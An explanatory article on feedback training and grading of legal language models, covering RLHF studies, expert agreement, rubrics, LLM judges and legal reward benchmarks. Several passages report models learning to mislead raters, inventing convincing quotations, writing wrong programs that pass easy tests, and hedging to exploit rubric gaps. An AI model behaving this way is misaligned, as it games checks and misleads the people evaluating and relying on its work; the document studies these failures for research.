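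For the questions, the reward came from one of two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This imitated the human raters, who wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average in a pilot.

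The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories. These raters could see the story and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, SFT → RLHF | Wrong answers approved, SFT → RLHF |
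|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the raters did worse than chance. The SFT model often defended a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence or contradicted itself halfway through, so raters could spot the error. After RLHF, the model invented more convincing quotations and stuck to its conclusion. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled raters far less often.

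Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and found that the reward models were not given the story. The model in training was given only the first few hundred tokens of it. According to GPT-4o, that excerpt lacked the information needed to answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The model therefore mostly had to guess, and the reward could reflect only how good the guess sounded. In their own run of the original set-up, the model learned to give the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

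They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent with the general reward model. With the other changes but without the story, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the story accounts for most of the gain. They reran only this one setting and did not repeat the human study. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same flaw, with roughly a third of the task descriptions cut short.

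Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that many developers have to shorten texts, and that they withheld the story because real judges don't have time to check long references. This choice, which the original paper didn't mention, limits the conclusion a good deal. The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but better evidence about feedback from a judge who can't see the source. Anyone who grades a legal memo without opening the cases is in the same position. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the same point about invented citations. Someone has to check the citations to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and checking is "the expensive step that preference pipelines skip".

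The corrected run is encouraging for feedback training. Its reward model was trained on ordinary people's general preferences, with no expert labels, and still raised accuracy by 23 points once its input included the story.

### How far experts agree

Experts know more than hired raters, but they don't always agree with each other. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

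$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the graders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each grade. Two lawyers who each pass 90 per cent of answers would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, so if they actually agree 91 per cent of the time, kappa is 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for more than two graders.

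For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts check model answers to 101 legal and financial tasks against the rubrics. The pairs' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.589, which means they disagreed on roughly one in five criteria if they passed about half of them. Independent experts who reviewed the rubrics themselves accepted 93.9 per cent of the criteria. Professionals seem to agree more easily on what an answer should contain than on whether a given answer contains it.

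Other legal studies report similar levels of agreement. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), law students, graduates and lawyers rated how well technical documents complied with AI regulation, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.651. One document about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s for the same legal requirement. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), annotators compared pairs of legal answers on 500 questions, and their agreement was 0.615.

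Graders agree much more when they have the correct answer. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers marked GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, with access to the official answers and the relevant documents. Their kappa was 0.88, although the task required no legal training. In the study by Savage and colleagues, physicians marked short answers to licensing questions and agreed on 97 per cent of the answers.

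Judging an answer in parts also helps experts agree. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts scored answers both by giving an overall mark and by labelling each separate point. Agreement on correctness was 11 per cent higher when they labelled each point. The seven Korean lawyers in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) likewise judged one legal issue at a time, deciding whether the answer covered it and reached the right conclusion.

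Kappa can be low even when graders almost always agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether AI analyses of human rights cases contained each expected step of reasoning. They agreed 97 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and expected chance agreement was about 96.5 per cent because nearly every analysis contained nearly every step. A test set like this can't show whether the graders would notice a missing step.

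Random disagreement harms training less than shared mistakes do. Suppose each lawyer labels a pair wrongly 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Over many similar pairs, the better answer still wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it about 1.4 points higher than the worse one. If most of the lawyers make the same mistake, the reward model learns it, even though the lawyers' measured agreement is high.

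### Rubrics and how a model can game them

With a rubric, an expert writes down their research before anyone grades an answer. For PRBench, 182 professionals wrote questions from their own work and gave each grading criterion a weight between −10 and 10. An answer fails if it doesn't meet a criterion worth 8 to 10 points. Criteria with negative weights penalise faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A second expert reviewed each rubric. The legal part has 500 tasks, with a median of 17 criteria each.

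PRBench scores answers by points earned as a share of the maximum, a method taken from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In November 2025 the best model scored 0.50 on PRBench's legal tasks and 0.37 on the harder half, which Akyürek and colleagues chose by looking at which tasks the models did worst on. An answer can lose points for omitting a useful extra, so these scores are not the share of correct answers. Models generally did better at following instructions and being practical than at legal or financial accuracy. We would expect this if surface quality were ahead of expert correctness, although the categories differ in difficulty.

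Once Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as a training reward, a model could exploit any gap in a rubric. In the Norland rubric, for example, the six-year period is worth 10 of the 20 points. We can score three answers with this rubric, then again with an added criterion that deducts 10 points for applying the two-year period to the contract.

| Answer | Original rubric | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
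| "Six years" | 20/20 = 1.0 | 20/20 = 1.0 |
| "Two years" | 10/20 = 0.5 | 0/20 = 0 |
| "Six years, but treat two years as the limit for this contract" | 20/20 = 1.0 | 10/20 = 0.5 |

Under the original rubric, the third answer gets full marks for contradicting itself. A model that tries many answers during training could produce one like this by chance, and the rubric would do nothing to discourage further hedging. The penalty fixes this case, but the expert has to foresee the problem.

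The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some evidence of this, since passing two easy tests amounts to a rubric with two criteria. The model learned to write wrong programs that passed both those tests and the three to five tests that human raters wrote. For one problem, the SFT model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full test set but usually failed a rater's first test, while the RLHF model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set and all the rater's tests. The RLHF model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on testing. Chandna and colleagues point out that the limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code.

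Longer rubrics make such tricks harder, and PRBench doesn't simply reward length. The three models with the longest answers wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring ones. But these models had not trained on PRBench, so their scores are weak evidence of how reliable its rubrics would be as a reward.

### Language models as judges

Experts can't grade the hundreds of thousands of answers that reinforcement learning produces, so developers use language models to apply the rubrics. On PRBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with experts on individual criteria about as closely as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.605 compared with 0.589. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.535.

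Grading a whole piece of legal writing is harder. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had language models sit a Polish qualifying exam for members of the board that hears public procurement appeals. GPT-4o graded their written work and gave much higher marks than the examining committee, even though its prompt included the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The gap was especially large for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, and GPT-4o missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee found. GPT-4o is an old model now, but the result shows that a good reference doesn't help a judge that fails to compare it closely with the answer.

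With short answers, LLM judges can be too strict instead. In *Beyond Case Law*, an LLM judge given the official answer agreed with the human graders in 88.3 per cent of cases. In 10.8 per cent it rejected an answer that they accepted, often because the answer was right but vague, and in 0.9 per cent it accepted an answer that they rejected. For training a legal model, a judge that is too strict is usually safer than one that is too lenient.

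*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 30 judges on Chinese legal tasks. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each question, and a program or a language model used it to score answers from about 30 models. The researchers paired answers whose scores clearly differed and kept a pair only if a human agreed that the higher-scoring answer was better, which left 1,331 pairs. In a blind recheck of 5 per cent of the pairs, humans agreed with each other about 79 per cent of the time.

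Claude Opus 4.7 did best, choosing the preferred answer in 86.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This doesn't show that it judges better than a lawyer, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which the human and the automatic score disagreed, and those were probably the hardest. They also tested whether a reference answer or a rubric written by the judge itself would help.

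| Judge | Question and answers only | With reference answer | With the judge's own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% | 80.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 86.1% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 79.3% | 75.9% |

Reference answers helped every judge. Rubrics the judges wrote themselves made little difference to four of them and made Kimi-K2.5 a much worse judge. Huang and colleagues think such rubrics are too general, because they list clarity and completeness where an expert would name the legal issue. This fits the idea that a rubric's value comes from the research behind it.

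Training a specialised judge also helped less than providing a reference answer. With a prompt alone, Qwen3-8B reached 75.7 per cent. After training on 39,000 legal preference pairs, it reached 73.0 per cent as a conventional reward model that outputs a score, and 79.0 per cent as a judge that writes out its verdict. The untrained model reached 82.3 per cent when given a reference answer.

They also checked whether better judges lead to better answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 100 questions, 50 from each of two legal benchmarks, and each judge picked one of the four as the best. Judges that ranked higher on the preference test nearly always picked better answers, but the gains were small. The average score rose from 51.0 with a single attempt to 54.3 with the best judge. A judge can only choose among the answers it gets, and reinforcement learning might do more with the same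 judge by changing what the model writes.

### A reward model for grounding and abstention

A different benchmark with the same name, LegalRewardBench, comes from Franzone and colleagues, whose test on Victorian criminal law fixes the passages that the model reads. They wanted a judge that prefers answers supported by those passages, and prefers a refusal when the passages don't contain the answer. They built their preference pairs in four steps:

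1. For each of the 100 questions, they assembled six sets of ten passages, three with the answer and three without. The irrelevant passages were either random or chosen by a search engine because they resembled the question.
2. Four models answered each question from each set, which gave 2,400 answers.
3. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer as an attempt or an abstention. It then labelled the attempts for faithfulness (whether the passages support the answer), correctness and completeness. For the last two, it had an expert's reference answer.
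4. A fixed rule compared every two answers to the same question and passages, and the researchers discarded ties.

If the passages contain the answer, the rule ranks an attempt above an abstention. It ranks two attempts by faithfulness, breaking ties by correctness and then by completeness. If the passages don't contain the answer, the rule ranks an abstention above any attempt and uses no other criterion.

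Under this order, when the right passage is there, an attempt that gets the law wrong still ranks above a refusal. Across all the tests with the right passage, roughly a fifth of the attempts fell short on faithfulness, correctness or completeness, so some of the pairs probably reward a flawed attempt. Kalai and colleagues warned against this incentive. A better rule for legal work would rank a wrong attempt below a refusal.

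The rule produced 1,220 pairs. In 957 of them, the answers differed in whether they attempted the question, so the benchmark mostly tests judgments about when to answer. Faithfulness decided only 169 pairs, correctness 56 and completeness 38.

It also had a problem with length. Abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and attempts about 100. The researchers used language models as reward models by taking the probability they give to an answer as its score. There are two usual ways of doing this:

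$$s(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar{s}(y) = \frac{s(y)}{T}$$

Here $x$ contains the question and the passages, and $T$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.6, the total $s$ is −6.1 for a 12-token refusal and −53.1 for a 104-token answer, so the refusal wins regardless of content. The average $\bar{s}$ is −0.51 for both. Averaging removes the refusal's advantage, and the researchers used it for their legal test. But a model can still learn during training that short texts tend to win or lose.

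They therefore had the model Ministral-8B rewrite the short texts to make the lengths more equal. When refusing was right, it expanded one-line refusals into two or three sentences. When refusing was wrong, it replaced the refusal with a confident answer that ignored the passages. They then trained the same model with DPO on different sets of pairs. The general pairs came from an existing benchmark on judging answers against supplied documents.

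| Training pairs | Accuracy on legal pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9% | 2.6 points |
| General pairs | 67.6% | 8.3 points |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.8% | 22.5 points |
| Length-balanced legal pairs and general pairs | 84.9% | 25.6 points |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. The original legal pairs helped less than general pairs without any law, and balancing the lengths seems to have made a very large difference.

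Part of that difference comes from the test. All the scores are for 280 pairs rewritten in the same way as the length-balanced training pairs, so the model trained on the original pairs was tested on a kind of comparison it had not seen. Besides changing length, the rewriting replaced needless refusals with invented answers, so pairs that had contrasted a supported answer with a refusal now contrasted it with an invention. Since Ministral-8B wrote the inventions, the model trained on the length-balanced pairs may have gained partly by learning to recognise Ministral-8B's style.

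In an appendix, Franzone and colleagues compare DPO with SFT using the same settings and 2,540 combined pairs. SFT uses only the preferred answer in each pair.

| Test pairs | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Legal, length-balanced | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

DPO won overwhelmingly on a test that favours it by design. The test measures whether the model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one, which is almost exactly what DPO trains it to do. The result shows that SFT is a poor way to train a judge, but the trained models wrote no legal answers, so it doesn't show that DPO makes a model write better ones.

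Transfer to US law was uneven. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 54.2 to 70.4 per cent. Before training, it had chosen "Yes" almost every time, so much of the gain came from correcting that bias. On 117 bar exam questions, its accuracy rose from 56.4 to 60.7 per cent, or five more correct choices. Two larger Qwen models trained in the same way gained less than 3 percentage points on either test.

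Language models also supplied all the labels. When three other models relabelled the answers, only 1.2 per cent of the preferences were reversed, though some others became ties. Models can make the same legal mistakes, so a sample checked by lawyers would be more convincing. The Chinese benchmark has stronger labels because humans verified every pair. But its preferred answers are longer, by a third on average and by nearly 90 per cent for tasks such as predicting a defendant's sentence, so a judge that favours long answers would score well on some of the benchmark even if it couldn't assess the legal content.

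### Which parts of correctness feedback captures

Results on the general pairs, which nobody rewrote, show what Ministral-8B learned. Each row below is based on about 50 pairs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

| What the judge had to prefer | Before training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining when the documents lack the answer | 30% | 78% |
| Answering when they contain it | 74% | 93% |
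| The more faithful answer to a question | 74% | 80% |
| The more faithful summary | 57% | 57% |
| The more complete answer to a question | 28% | 50% |

Abstention improved most. It is also the easiest quality to label, because anyone can see whether a text answers the question, and the four labelling models agreed on this almost perfectly. Deciding whether abstaining was right is harder in practice. The researchers knew which sets of passages contained the answer because they had put it there, but a law firm can't be sure that the passages its search tool finds contain the answer.

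Faithfulness is harder to judge. The labelling models gave the same verdict 84 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 because they rated most answers as fully supported. Franzone and colleagues read 40 of the trained model's mistakes on the general pairs. In 28 per cent of them, the answers were long and the unfaithful one was fluent and closely followed the source's structure. The misgrounded citations in the Stanford audit were hard to catch for similar reasons. The small Thomson model's citation results suggest that feedback can still reduce such errors if the judge checks claims one at a time against the source.

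Judges can recognise the correct legal conclusion fairly reliably if they have a reference answer. In *LexReward*, feedback from a model without one still improved predictions of charges and sentences, so a reference isn't always necessary. But if the law has been amended since the reference was written, a judge relying on it will mark the up-to-date answer wrong. Neither legal reward benchmark separately scores whether an answer uses the law in force.

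Current feedback is weakest on completeness. After DPO, Ministral-8B did no better than chance at choosing between complete and incomplete answers, and failures of this kind made up 55 per cent of the 40 mistakes. It often preferred a bare conclusion to an answer that set out the exceptions. This is partly because the training data had far more pairs about abstention than about completeness. A missing exception is also hard to notice without an expert's rubric that lists it.

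Reference answers help judges less on drafting tasks, where different documents can be equally good. On the Chinese writing tasks, a reference raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 82.7 to 85.5 per cent but lowered GPT-4o's from 68.5 to 65.3 and Kimi-K2.5's from 71.8 to 66.5.
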